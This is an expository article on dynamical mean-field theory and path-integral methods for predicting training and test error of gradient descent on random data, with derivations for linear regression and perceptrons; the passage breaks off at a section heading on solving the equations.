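# Dynamical mean-field theory of learning: path-integral methods for high-dimensional training on random data

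## What problem do these methods solve?

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) is a family of statistical physics techniques for predicting how a very large system with random ingredients changes over time. It replaces the many interacting variables with one typical variable and calculates the effect of the others from that variable's own statistics. Physicists first developed it for magnets with random interactions. From around 1990 they also applied it to machine learning, where the variables are a model's adjustable parameters and the randomness is in the data. If a model has many parameters and learns from a comparably large random dataset, its error follows nearly the same curve for different random draws of the data. DMFT gives equations for that curve.

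### The model problem

Linear regression is the simplest case, and the tutorial by Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, sets it up as follows. There are $n$ examples, each consisting of $d$ input numbers and a label. The inputs fill a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so that every row has length close to 1. A teacher, meaning a fixed rule that the learner does not know, generates the labels:

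$$y = X w^* + \varepsilon .$$

Here $w^*$ is a list of $d$ weights whose average square is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is label noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The learner, or student, has its own weights $w$ and predicts $Xw$. Its training error is the average squared mistake on the $n$ examples it learns from:

$$E_{\text{train}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\,\lvert y - Xw(t)\rvert^2 .$$

The test error is the expected squared mistake on a fresh example from the same teacher. Such an example is independent of $w$, so averaging over its random inputs leaves only the distance between student and teacher, plus the noise that no student can predict:

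$$E_{\text{test}}(t) = \frac{1}{d}\,\lvert w^* - w(t)\rvert^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

Training proceeds by gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the training error with infinitely small steps. With a convenient unit of time it reads

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,X^\top\big(y - Xw\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{d}.$$

The task is to predict the training and test errors at every time $t$ in the proportional limit, where $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with the data ratio $\alpha$ fixed. This is feasible because the test error is an average over $d$ weights and the training error is an average over $n$ examples, and in the limit such averages no longer vary from one random dataset to another. When a small set of these averages is enough to predict the errors, physicists call them order parameters.

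Classical statistics mostly keeps $d$ fixed while $n$ grows. Each weight then has a squared estimation error of order $1/n$, so the total over $d$ weights is of order $d/n$ and vanishes. In the proportional limit, $d/n$ equals $1/\alpha$ and does not vanish. This limit also changes the speed of learning. Gradient flow shrinks the student's error along each eigenvector of $X^\top X/\alpha$ at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, this matrix is close to the identity and the error shrinks at nearly the same rate in all directions. At finite $\alpha$, as Bordelon and Pehlevan show, the non-zero eigenvalues spread over the interval from $(1-\alpha^{-1/2})^2$ to $(1+\alpha^{-1/2})^2$. With 100 examples per parameter, the rates run from 0.81 to 1.21. With four, they run from 0.25 to 2.25, a ninefold range, and no single time constant describes training. If $\alpha$ is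 below 1, the examples do not span the space of weights, and the student never moves along the remaining $d-n$ directions.

That last case matters because modern networks often have more parameters than examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that the worst-case guarantees of classical learning theory often fail to explain how heavily overparameterised models behave in practice. DMFT is meant to describe typical behaviour instead, but it assumes that the data come from a known random distribution.

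### Fresh examples and reused ones

The problem is easier when the student sees each example only once. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved this one-pass case for a network that sums the outputs of one layer of hidden units. Because each new example is independent of the current weights, the signals it produces in the hidden units of student and teacher are jointly Gaussian for large $d$, and their covariances are the overlaps (scaled inner products) between the weight vectors. The expected change in the overlaps at each step therefore depends only on the overlaps, so they obey a closed set of ordinary differential equations, with time measured as the number of examples seen divided by $d$. A student with three hidden units learning from a teacher with three needs 15 numbers, six for student–student overlaps and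 nine for student–teacher overlaps, however large $d$ is. In the solution, the error stalls on a plateau while all three student units imitate the teacher in the same way, and falls again once each unit specialises on a different teacher unit.

Gradient descent on a fixed training set breaks the independence on which this rests. The effect shows up after one step. Take training example $i$, and let $r_i$ be the label minus the student's prediction. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes weight $j$ by many contributions, of which example $i$ supplies $(\eta/\alpha)X_{ij}r_i$. That is tiny, of order $1/\sqrt d$. But the next prediction on the same example multiplies each of these changes by $X_{ij}$ again and sums over all $d$ weights:

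$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} X_{ij}\cdot\frac{\eta}{\alpha}X_{ij}\,r_i \;=\; \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\,r_i\sum_{j=1}^{d} X_{ij}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\,r_i .$$

The $d$ tiny changes all have the same sign on a training example and add up to an effect of order one, whereas on a fresh example they have random signs and nearly cancel. The student's prediction on a training example therefore depends on its earlier mistake on that example. After many steps, the prediction and its error depend on every earlier mistake on that example, each weakened or reshaped by what has happened since.

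*Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method* (Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2026) also shows that predictions on the training set have a Gaussian part and a memory term. Treating the data as independent of the weights gives only the Gaussian part, which follows from the central limit theorem and has a covariance that one can compute. To find the memory term, the paper expands each weight in powers of the single matrix entry $X_{ij}$. The zeroth-order term gives the Gaussian part, the first-order term gives the memory, and the higher-order terms vanish in the limit. The memory is a sum of the example's past error signals, each multiplied by the response of the current parameters to a perturbation at that earlier time.

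In the perceptron, a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, the consequences are easy to see. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, trained one with 10,000 inputs on only 5,000 examples. The weighted sums on the training examples were plainly not Gaussian, and the shape of their distribution varied widely with the learning rule. On fresh examples they stay Gaussian, so training error and test error drift apart. Coolen and Saad list four conditions that the older theory needed:

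- a teacher that generates the task
- a very large number of inputs
- a finite number of hidden units
- a training set much larger than the number of weight updates

The last one fails as soon as examples repeat. They avoided this problem by tracking the full joint distribution of student and teacher signals, in effect infinitely many numbers at each moment instead of a few. Their equations were exact for batch Hebbian learning, the simplest rule they tried, and matched simulations very closely for the others.

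The echo can also help the student. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, studied labels that depend on the input through a single hidden direction $z$. One of their examples is the cubic $z^3-3z$, which has zero correlation with $z$. One-pass training with one example per step needs on the order of $d^2$ steps to start learning this direction, because a fresh example gives almost no linear signal about it. With $d = 5{,}000$ and $n = 15{,}000$, two gradient steps on the same batch already gave the student a clear overlap with the direction, while training on fresh batches learned nothing. The first step leaves a trace of each label in the prediction for that example, so the second step in effect works with a transformed label that does correlate with $z$. For an even function of $z$, such as the fourth-order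 polynomial of the same family, neither method finds the direction in any finite number of steps. The proof covers a fixed number of finite-sized steps with the output layer frozen. Dandi and colleagues expect the result to extend to gradient flow but do not prove it.

### What the theory delivers

With reused data, no short list of quantities at a single time is enough in general. DMFT closes the equations by keeping functions of two times. In the regression problem the main ones are the correlation function

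$$C(t,t') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(w^*_j - w_j(t)\big)\big(w^*_j - w_j(t')\big)$$

and the response function $R(t,t')$, the average change in a weight's mistake at time $t$ per unit of a small push to that weight at an earlier time $t'$. The test error is $C(t,t)+\sigma^2$. A second pair of functions does the same job for the $n$ training residuals, and its correlation at equal times is the training error.

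The theory replaces the $n+d$ coupled equations with two random equations, one for a typical weight and one for a typical training example. Each contains Gaussian noise and a memory term that depends on the variable's past values. The noise in the weight equation has the correlations of the residuals, scaled by $1/\alpha$, and the noise in the example equation has the correlations of the weights. Each equation therefore determines the statistics of the noise in the other, and the solution is the set of functions for which the two are consistent. Physicists call each of these equations an effective process.

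Solving the equations numerically over $T$ time steps requires tables with about $T^2$ entries, regardless of $n$ and $d$, whereas one-pass theory needs a few numbers per step.

### Origins and names

The method grew out of work on noisy physical systems in the 1970s. Martin, Siggia and Rose (1973), in *Statistical Dynamics of Classical Systems*, rewrote the statistics of a randomly driven variable as closed equations that contain only its correlations at pairs of points and its response to small disturbances. To do so, they introduced an auxiliary variable more or less by hand. According to the review by Hertz, Roudi and Sollich (2016), *Path integral methods for the dynamics of stochastic and disordered systems*, Janssen, De Dominicis and Peliti then found a more natural origin for this variable. It appears automatically when one writes down the probability of an entire trajectory and sums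 over all trajectories in a path integral.

In this form, the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1 whatever values the random interactions take, so one can average the path integral over those interactions directly. In equilibrium calculations, the normalising constant depends on the random interactions, and the usual remedy is the replica method, which averages over several copies of the system at once. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) credits De Dominicis with pointing out that the path integral avoids this difficulty. In 1978 he applied it to spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths and signs. A few years later Sompolinsky and Zippelius used it for a standard spin-glass model with continuous instead of two-valued spins, as *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) describes. In learning, the random dataset takes the place of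 the random interactions.

Horner carried the technique over to a perceptron with two-valued weights in 1992. The closest ancestor of the present theory is Heimel and Coolen (2001), *Supervised learning with restricted training sets*. Their student perceptron learns from a teacher perceptron by drawing examples at random, again and again, from a fixed set of $n=\alpha d$. They averaged the path integral over all possible training sets and reduced the problem to the signal $u(t)$ that one typical training example produces in the student. In the version where every update uses the whole training set, it obeys

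$$u(t) = m(t)\,v + z(t) + \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\int_0^t R(t,s)\,F\big(u(s),v\big)\,ds .$$

Here $v$ is the teacher's signal for the same example, $m(t)$ is the overlap between student and teacher, $z(t)$ is Gaussian noise correlated in time, and $F$ is the learning rule. The integral is the echo computed above, summed over the whole past. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the integral vanishes, leaving the ordinary differential equations of one-pass learning.

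Heimel and Coolen solved their equations numerically for two learning rules at five data ratios $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 4, and compared the results with simulations at $d=6{,}000$. The predicted training and test errors were very close to the simulated ones throughout. Each simulation was a single run, so the agreement also supports the premise that one dataset behaves like the average. As $\alpha$ grew, the test error fell, the training error rose, and the gap between them shrank. Unlike earlier equilibrium methods, their derivation does not require the learning rule to be the gradient of some function. For the final state of training with weight decay, they reduced the theory to four numbers. This reduction relies on an assumption from spin-glass theory that they could not prove, but its predictions also matched the simulations.

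These methods go by several names. MSRJD and MSRDJ are both initials of the physicists Martin, Siggia, Rose, Janssen and De Dominicis. Heimel and Coolen use "generating functional analysis", *A Dynamical Mean-Field Theory for Learning in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2020) uses "dynamical functional analysis" for the same calculation, and much recent work on learning uses "dynamical mean-field theory" (DMFT). In condensed-matter physics, DMFT also refers to a related theory of interacting electrons in solids. The dynamical cavity method is a different derivation, which adds one weight or one example to the system and tracks how the rest responds. Bordelon and Pehlevan use both derivations for the regression problem and get the same equations.

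## How does a path integral turn training into a few order parameters?

The path-integral derivation of the two effective processes starts from an integral over all possible training trajectories. The data matrix $X$ appears in this integral in a form simple enough to average over, and in the proportional limit the averaged integral depends on only a few two-time functions. For gradient flow on linear regression, one can carry out every step by hand.

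### Two relations that are linear in the data

Let $h(t) = w^* - w(t)$ be the weight error, and let training start from $w(0)=0$, so that $h(0)=w^*$. Substituting the teacher's labels into gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\frac1\alpha X^\top X\,h - \frac1\alpha X^\top\varepsilon .$$

The first term contains $X$ twice, which makes the average over $X$ awkward. Bordelon and Pehlevan avoid the problem by treating the residuals $\Delta = y - Xw$, the mistakes on the $n$ training examples, as variables in their own right:

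$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\frac1\alpha X^\top\Delta + j, \qquad \Delta = Xh + \varepsilon + j_\Delta .$$

Each relation is now linear in $X$, but this requires a second set of $n$ variables. The functions $j(t)$ and $j_\Delta(t)$ are small external pushes used only to define responses, and they are zero in real training.

### Trajectories as an integral

The next step is to cut time into short steps of length $\tau$ and to impose the update rule at each step with a delta function, a spike that is zero unless its argument vanishes. A delta function is also a Fourier integral over an auxiliary variable, which by custom wears a hat:

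$$\delta(a) = \int \frac{d\hat a}{2\pi}\, e^{i\hat a a} .$$

A single variable that takes a single step shows why this helps. Suppose $h_1 = h_0 - \tau a h_0 + \tau j$, where $a$ is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The probability density of $h_1$, averaged over $a$, is

$$p(h_1) = \Big\langle \int\frac{d\hat h}{2\pi}\, e^{\,i\hat h\,(h_1-h_0+\tau a h_0-\tau j)} \Big\rangle_a = \int\frac{d\hat h}{2\pi}\, e^{\,i\hat h\,(h_1-h_0-\tau j)\;-\;\frac12 s^2\tau^2h_0^2\,\hat h^2} .$$

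The Fourier integral puts $a$ in an exponent, where it is easy to average over. The result describes a variable that moves by $\tau j$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s\tau|h_0|$. In general, terms linear in $\hat h$ give the deterministic part of the motion, and quadratic terms give the Gaussian noise. We will use the same rule to read off the effective processes at the end.

Physicists call $\hat h$ the response field. Differentiating the integral with respect to a push brings down a factor of $-i\hat h$, so for any quantity $O$ that depends on the trajectory,

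$$\frac{\partial \langle O\rangle}{\partial j(t')} = -i\,\big\langle O\,\hat h(t')\big\rangle .$$

An average that contains one response field is therefore the response of the remaining factors to a push at time $t'$.

Doing this for every weight, every residual and every time step, and then letting $\tau$ shrink to zero, gives the generating functional for the regression problem:

$$Z = \int \mathcal D h\,\mathcal D\hat h\,\mathcal D\Delta\,\mathcal D\hat\Delta\; \exp\Big\{ i\!\int\! dt\,\Big[\hat h\cdot\Big(\frac{dh}{dt}+\frac1\alpha X^\top\Delta - j\Big) + \hat\Delta\cdot\big(\Delta - Xh-\varepsilon-j_\Delta\big)\Big]\Big\} .$$

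The symbol $\mathcal D$ means integration over the values at all time steps, with the factors of $2\pi$ included. To avoid a continuous-time integral, one can take the large-$d$ limit with a fixed number of steps and shrink the steps afterwards. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that this gives the same final equations.

### Why the average needs no replicas

$Z$ equals 1 for every dataset $X$, because we can integrate over the time steps one at a time, starting with the last. With all earlier values fixed, the last delta function integrates to 1. The same then holds for the one before it, and so on back to the start of training. This requires each update to depend only on earlier values, which physicists call the Itô convention.

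One can therefore average $Z$ over the data directly. Bordelon (2026), in *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions*, describes the extra steps that the replica method needs in equilibrium calculations. The method computes the average for a whole number $k$ of copies, then continues the result to $k\to0$ using a guess about how the copies relate to each other. Mathematicians worry about whether the whole-number values determine the continuation, how to justify the guess, and taking the system size to infinity before $k$ goes to 0.

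The dynamical approach avoids all of this at finite times. It can face a similar difficulty later, because analytical work on the late stages of glassy dynamics usually needs a guess about how $C(t,t')$ depends on its two times. Bordelon compares the role of this guess to that of the guess in the replica method, although one can check the dynamical guess against a full numerical solution.

The initial weights must also not depend on the dataset. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, require their distribution to be independent of the data and to factorise over the weights. Zero or random initial weights satisfy this condition. In *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model*, by Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues (2017), the dynamics can instead start from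 a thermal equilibrium state for the same random data. The normalising constant of that state depends on the data, so the path integral needs replicas for the initial state, and the effective process gains an extra term that ties a weight to its starting value.

### Averaging over the data

In the exponent of $Z$, each matrix entry $X_{ij}$ appears once, multiplied by

$$i\,b_{ij}, \qquad b_{ij} = \int dt\,\Big[\frac1\alpha\,\Delta_i(t)\,\hat h_j(t) - \hat\Delta_i(t)\,h_j(t)\Big].$$

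The entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, so the average turns each factor $e^{iX_{ij}b_{ij}}$ into $e^{-b_{ij}^2/2d}$. Expanding the square and summing over all examples $i$ and weights $j$ produces products of two sums, one over examples and one over weights. Four overlaps are enough to write down the result:

| Order parameter | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $C(t,t')$ | $\frac1d\sum_j h_j(t)\,h_j(t')$ | Correlation of weight errors; $C(t,t)+\sigma^2$ is the test error |
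| $R(t,t')$ | $-\frac{i}{d}\sum_j h_j(t)\,\hat h_j(t')$ | Response of a weight error to a push on it at time $t'$ |
| $C_\Delta(t,t')$ | $\frac1n\sum_i \Delta_i(t)\,\Delta_i(t')$ | Correlation of residuals; $C_\Delta(t,t)$ is the training error |
| $R_\Delta(t,t')$ | $-\frac{i}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i(t)\,\hat\Delta_i(t')$ | Response of a residual to a push on it at time $t'$ |

In terms of these, the average over $X$ and over the label noise is

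$$\exp\Big\{-\frac12\!\iint\! dt\,dt'\Big[\frac1\alpha C_\Delta(t,t')\,\hat h(t)\!\cdot\!\hat h(t') + \big(C(t,t')+\sigma^2\big)\,\hat\Delta(t)\!\cdot\!\hat\Delta(t')\Big] - d\!\iint\! dt\,dt'\,R_\Delta(t,t')\,R(t',t)\Big\} .$$

The factor $1/\alpha$ in the first term is the product of two factors of $1/\alpha$ from the gradient, $1/d$ from the variance of the data, and $n$ from the sum over examples, since $n/(d\alpha^2) = 1/\alpha$. The label noise $\varepsilon_i$ keeps the same value throughout training, so it adds the same $\sigma^2$ at every pair of times.

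After averaging over $X$, the weights no longer influence one another through its particular entries, and each weight and each example interacts only with the overlaps.

### The action and its saddle point

The overlaps still depend on the trajectories, so the integral does not yet separate into independent pieces. To separate it, one treats the overlaps as integration variables and enforces their definitions with further delta functions, which introduce conjugate variables $\hat C$ for $C$ and $\hat C_\Delta$ for $C_\Delta$. The response functions need no additional conjugate variables because they occur only as the product $R_\Delta R$, which one can split so that each multiplies the sum that defines the other.

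After this step the exponent contains no products of different weights or different examples. The integral over weights becomes the same one-variable integral $\mathcal Z_h$ raised to the power $d$, and the integral over examples becomes $\mathcal Z_\Delta$ raised to the power $n=\alpha d$. The whole expression takes the form

$$Z = \int \mathcal D C\,\mathcal D\hat C\,\mathcal D C_\Delta\,\mathcal D\hat C_\Delta\,\mathcal D R\,\mathcal D R_\Delta\; e^{-d\,S},$$

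where the action $S$ does not grow with $d$:

$$S = -\frac12\!\iint\!\big[\hat C\,C+\alpha\,\hat C_\Delta\,C_\Delta\big] - \iint R_\Delta(t,t')\,R(t',t) - \ln\mathcal Z_h - \alpha\ln\mathcal Z_\Delta .$$

The two one-variable integrals are

$$\mathcal Z_h = \int\!\mathcal D h\,\mathcal D\hat h\,\exp\Big\{i\!\int\! dt\,\hat h(t)\Big[\frac{dh}{dt}+\int\! dt'R_\Delta(t,t')h(t')\Big] - \frac12\!\iint\!\Big[\frac1\alpha C_\Delta\,\hat h\hat h' + \hat C\,hh'\Big]\Big\},$$

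$$\mathcal Z_\Delta = \int\!\mathcal D \Delta\,\mathcal D\hat \Delta\,\exp\Big\{i\!\int\! dt\,\hat \Delta(t)\Big[\Delta(t)+\frac1\alpha\int\! dt'R(t,t')\Delta(t')\Big] - \frac12\!\iint\!\Big[(C+\sigma^2)\,\hat \Delta\hat \Delta' + \hat C_\Delta\,\Delta\Delta'\Big]\Big\},$$

with a prime marking the value at time $t'$.

As $d$ grows, the factor $e^{-dS}$ concentrates the integral around the saddle point, where $S$ is stationary, which is why the errors stop varying from one dataset to another. Bordelon and Pehlevan also use the curvature of $S$ to calculate the corrections at finite $d$. The order parameters scatter around the saddle point by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$, and their mean shifts by an amount of order $1/d$.

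Setting the derivatives of $S$ to zero gives six conditions, in which the angle brackets denote averages over the one-variable integrals:

$$C = \langle hh'\rangle,\quad R = -i\langle h\hat h'\rangle,\quad C_\Delta=\langle\Delta\Delta'\rangle,\quad R_\Delta=-i\langle\Delta\hat\Delta'\rangle,\quad \hat C = \alpha\langle\hat\Delta\hat\Delta'\rangle,\quad \hat C_\Delta = \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\langle\hat h\hat h'\rangle .$$

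The first four repeat the definitions of the overlaps, but with averages over one typical variable in place of sums over weights or examples. The last two concern $\hat C$ and $\hat C_\Delta$, which are zero and have no counterpart in real training. If they were not zero, the terms $\hat C\,hh'$ and $\hat C_\Delta\,\Delta\Delta'$ would make some trajectories more likely than the dynamics allow.

Each response field stands for a derivative with respect to a push, so the average of two response fields is a second derivative of $Z$. Normalisation keeps $Z=1$ whatever the pushes are, so all its derivatives vanish. Hence $\langle\hat h\hat h'\rangle = \langle\hat\Delta\hat\Delta'\rangle = 0$ and $\hat C=\hat C_\Delta=0$. By causality, a push cannot change the past, so $R(t,t')$ and $R_\Delta(t,t')$ vanish for $t<t'$. In the Itô convention, $R(t,t)$ vanishes as well.

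These values are consistent with the requirement that $Z=1$. With $\hat C=\hat C_\Delta=0$, both one-variable integrals equal 1, and the term with $R_\Delta(t,t')R(t',t)$ is zero because one of its factors is always a response before its cause. The action at the saddle point is therefore exactly 0.

### The two effective processes

What remains of $\mathcal Z_h$ and $\mathcal Z_\Delta$ has the form of the one-step example above, with terms linear and quadratic in a response field. The linear terms give the motion and the quadratic terms give the noise:

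$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\int_0^t R_\Delta(t,s)\,h(s)\,ds + \xi(t), \qquad \langle\xi(t)\xi(t')\rangle = \frac1\alpha\,C_\Delta(t,t'),$$

$$\Delta(t) = z(t)+\varepsilon - \frac1\alpha\int_0^t R(t,s)\,\Delta(s)\,ds, \qquad \langle z(t)z(t')\rangle = C(t,t').$$

Here $\xi$ and $z$ are Gaussian with mean 0, $\varepsilon$ is a single Gaussian number with variance $\sigma^2$, and $h(0)$ is drawn from the distribution of the teacher's weights. A push enters each equation in the same place as the noise, so the response functions are $R(t,t') = \langle\partial h(t)/\partial\xi(t')\rangle$ and $R_\Delta(t,t')=\langle\partial\Delta(t)/\partial z(t')\rangle$.

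Printed versions differ in the covariance of $\xi$. Bordelon and Pehlevan include the factor $1/\alpha$ in their cavity calculation and appendix but omit it from their summary of the two processes. Bordelon includes it in the later lecture notes. The factor is needed because the noise from a random choice of examples must disappear with unlimited data, as $\alpha\to\infty$, and it does so only with the factor.

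In the equation for a training example, the term $z(t)+\varepsilon$ is the mistake the student would make at time $t$ on a fresh example, and its variance is the test error $C(t,t)+\sigma^2$. The integral is the effect of the example's own earlier residuals, and it accounts for the entire gap between training error and test error.

In the weight equation, $\xi(t)$ represents the randomness of the data. Gradient flow is deterministic once the dataset and starting point are fixed, but each weight $j$ is pushed by $-\frac1\alpha\sum_i X_{ij}\Delta_i(t)$, a sum of many small terms whose signs are unrelated to whether that weight is right or wrong. Across the weights, this sum has a Gaussian distribution. Because the entries $X_{ij}$ stay the same and the residuals change gradually, a weight that the data push upwards now will probably be pushed upwards a little later too. Physicists call noise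 with such correlations in time coloured, whereas white noise is independent from moment to moment.

The memory term carries the influence of a weight's own past, which returns through the examples. Solving the example equation for the response of a residual gives a series,

$$R_\Delta(t,t') = \delta(t-t') - \frac1\alpha R(t,t') + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\int_{t'}^{t} R(t,s)\,R(s,t')\,ds - \dots,$$

and the weight equation becomes

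$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h(t) + \frac1\alpha\int_0^t R(t,s)\,h(s)\,ds - \dots + \xi(t).$$

The term $-h(t)$ pulls the weight towards the teacher's value, and it is the only term that remains when data are unlimited. The integral weakens this pull. An error in weight $j$ shifts the predictions on all the training examples, and gradient descent reduces the resulting residuals partly by moving the other weights. By time $t$, those weights have already compensated for some of the error, so the residuals produce a smaller gradient to correct weight $j$.

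The same series shows that $R_\Delta$ depends only on $R$, and the example equation gives $C_\Delta$ in terms of $C$, $R$ and $\sigma^2$. The theory therefore has two unknown functions, $C$ and $R$, which the next section solves for.

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, reach the same result with a different path integral. They average over the data in one step, without keeping the residuals as separate variables. This produces a determinant, and they obtain one random equation for a typical weight. They define $\alpha$ as parameters per example, the inverse of the convention here, and their loss lacks the factor $1/n$. After conversion to the conventions here, and with full-batch training, their memory kernel is $R_\Delta$ and their noise covariance is $C_\Delta/\alpha$.

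One can also test the prefactors without solving anything, by expanding the test error for short times. The exact solution of gradient flow needs only the average eigenvalue of $X^\top X/\alpha$, which is 1, and the average squared eigenvalue, which is $1+1/\alpha$. It gives

$$C(t,t) = 1 - 2t + \Big(2+\frac{2}{\alpha}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\Big)t^2+\dots$$

The effective processes reproduce this. The memory term contributes $1/\alpha$ to the coefficient of $t^2$, and the noise term contributes $(1+\sigma^2)/\alpha$. For $\alpha=2$ without label noise, the coefficient is 3, whereas omitting the factor $1/\alpha$ from the noise term would give 3.5.

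### The cavity derivation as a check

The cavity method derives the same two equations without delta functions or response fields. It adds one parameter to a system that has already been trained without it, then works out how the system affects that parameter.

Let the new parameter have error $h_0(t)$ and bring a new column $X_{i0}$ of data. It changes the prediction on example $i$ by $X_{i0}h_0$, which is of order $1/\sqrt d$. That is small enough to treat as a push on the residuals:

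$$\tilde\Delta_i(t) = \Delta_i(t) + \sum_{k}\int_0^t \frac{\partial\Delta_i(t)}{\partial j_{\Delta,k}(s)}\,X_{k0}\,h_0(s)\,ds .$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the residual in the old system and $\tilde\Delta_i$ the residual in the enlarged one. The new parameter obeys the same gradient rule as the others, so

$$\frac{dh_0}{dt} = -\frac1\alpha\sum_i X_{i0}\,\Delta_i(t) - \frac1\alpha\int_0^t\Big[\sum_{i,k}X_{i0}\,\frac{\partial\Delta_i(t)}{\partial j_{\Delta,k}(s)}\,X_{k0}\Big]h_0(s)\,ds .$$

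In the first sum, the old residuals are independent of the new column, so by the central limit theorem the sum is Gaussian with covariance $C_\Delta/\alpha$. In the second, the terms with $i\neq k$ have random signs and nearly cancel, while those with $i=k$ add up to $\alpha R_\Delta(t,s)$. The prefactor $1/\alpha$ cancels the $\alpha$, which gives the weight equation above.

The second half of the argument adds a new example with inputs $x$ and residual $\Delta_0$. Training on it slightly shifts every weight error $h_k$. The sum $x\cdot h$ over the unshifted errors gives the Gaussian term $z(t)$, and the same sum over the shifts gives $-\frac1\alpha\int R\,\Delta_0$. The new parameter and the new example are typical of the enlarged system, so the two equations hold for every parameter and example.

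The cavity argument is shorter and shows where each term comes from. Bordelon regards the path integral as more systematic and better suited to complicated models and finite-size corrections. Neither is a proof in this form, because the path integral assumes that the saddle point dominates and the cavity argument assumes that responses to small perturbations add linearly. A later section covers what has been proved. The two methods also agree beyond regression: Agoritsas and colleagues derived their perceptron equations both ways and obtained the same result. As a further test, they examined thermal equilibrium, where the dynamical equations must reproduce the results of the static cavity and replica methods.

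### Losses that are not quadratic

The linear problem is unusually simple because Gaussian noise stays Gaussian under linear equations. With another loss, the same derivation still leads to two effective processes, but one of them becomes non-linear.

Agoritsas and colleagues studied a perceptron with $d$ weights on a sphere, so that the average squared weight stays at 1. Each of the $n=\alpha d$ random examples contributes a loss $\ell(u_i)$ that depends on the signal $u_i = \sum_j X_{ij}w_j$. A typical choice is zero if the signal exceeds a threshold and half the squared shortfall if it does not. The labels are random, so there is no rule to learn and no test error to speak of. Their interest was in glasses, for which the model is a simplified stand-in, and their equations allow thermal noise and friction with memory. For plain gradient flow from random starting weights, and in the time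 unit used here, the result reads

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -k(t)\,w(t) + \int_0^t M(t,s)\,w(s)\,ds + \xi(t),$$

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -k(t)\,u(t) - \frac1\alpha\,\ell'\big(u(t)\big) + \int_0^t M(t,s)\,u(s)\,ds + \tilde\xi(t).$$

The noises $\xi$ and $\tilde\xi$ are independent and have the same covariance. It and the other coefficients are averages over the second equation:

$$\langle\xi(t)\xi(t')\rangle = \frac1\alpha\big\langle\ell'(u(t))\,\ell'(u(t'))\big\rangle,\qquad M(t,t') = -\frac{\delta\langle\ell'(u(t))\rangle}{\delta P(t')},\qquad k(t) = \nu(t)+\langle\ell''(u(t))\rangle .$$

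$P(t')$ is a small shift of the signal inside the loss at a time $t'$ before $t$, and $\nu(t)$ is the value that keeps the weights on the sphere. The minus sign in $M$ follows from the derivation. Agoritsas and colleagues include it in their derivation but omit it from their summary. Mignacco and colleagues subtract the shift instead of adding it, so their formula correctly has a plus sign.

Each ingredient has a counterpart in regression. The noise is again the imprint of the data, with the residual replaced by the slope of the loss. The kernel $M$ is the delayed part of the response, which weakens the pull on a weight because other weights have compensated. The curvature $\langle\ell''\rangle$ takes the place of the coefficient 1 in front of $-h(t)$. Since the weight equation is linear, one can also solve it for the effect of a single example and write the signal as

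$$u(t) = z(t) - \frac1\alpha\int_0^t R(t,s)\,\ell'\big(u(s)\big)\,ds, \qquad \langle z(t)z(t')\rangle = C(t,t'),$$

where $C$ and $R$ are now the correlation and response of the weights themselves. This is Heimel and Coolen's equation for a typical example, without the teacher's contribution.

The function $\ell'$ makes the signal non-Gaussian. With the one-sided loss, for example, the force acts only on examples below the threshold, which skews the distribution of signals. Coolen and Saad had seen this kind of distortion in their simulations. But a weight that starts out Gaussian remains Gaussian, because its equation is linear and has Gaussian noise.

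In regression, $C$ and $R$ obey closed equations because two-time averages fully determine the distribution of a Gaussian variable. For a general loss, the averages that define $M$ and the noise depend on the whole distribution of trajectories $u(t)$, and no formula expresses them through $C$ and $R$. Agoritsas and colleagues contrast this with the spherical $p$-spin models, the standard solvable models of glasses, where the weight equation has the same form but the kernels are simple powers and products of the correlation and response. For the perceptron out of equilibrium, one has to simulate the random equation for $u$ many times and adjust the kernels until they match the averages computed from the simulated trajectories.

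Random labels can't be used to study generalisation, so Mignacco and colleagues used inputs that form clusters along a hidden direction, with each input's label determined by its cluster. They used supersymmetric notation, which combines each weight and its response field into one variable on an extended time axis. A single function then contains both $C$ and $R$, and the integral over weights reduces to the logarithm of a determinant. The hidden direction adds one more order parameter, the overlap $m(t)$ between the weights and that direction, which follows a deterministic ordinary differential equation.

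With two clusters the test error depends only on this overlap and on the size of the weights:

$$\text{fraction of mistakes} = \frac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{m(t)}{\sqrt{2\,s^2\,C(t,t)}}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the inputs around a cluster centre and erfc is the complementary error function. It is the probability that Gaussian scatter carries a fresh input across the decision boundary. The training error has no such formula, and one must average the loss over the non-Gaussian process.

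## How are the equations solved, and what do they say about linear regression?

For linear regression with independent inputs, the two effective processes can be solved exactly using only a Fourier transform and the quadratic formula. The solution gives the test error at every training time and explains why the error peaks when there are as many examples as parameters. Most other losses have no such solution, so we have to solve the equations on a computer.

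### The response function and the eigenvalues of the data

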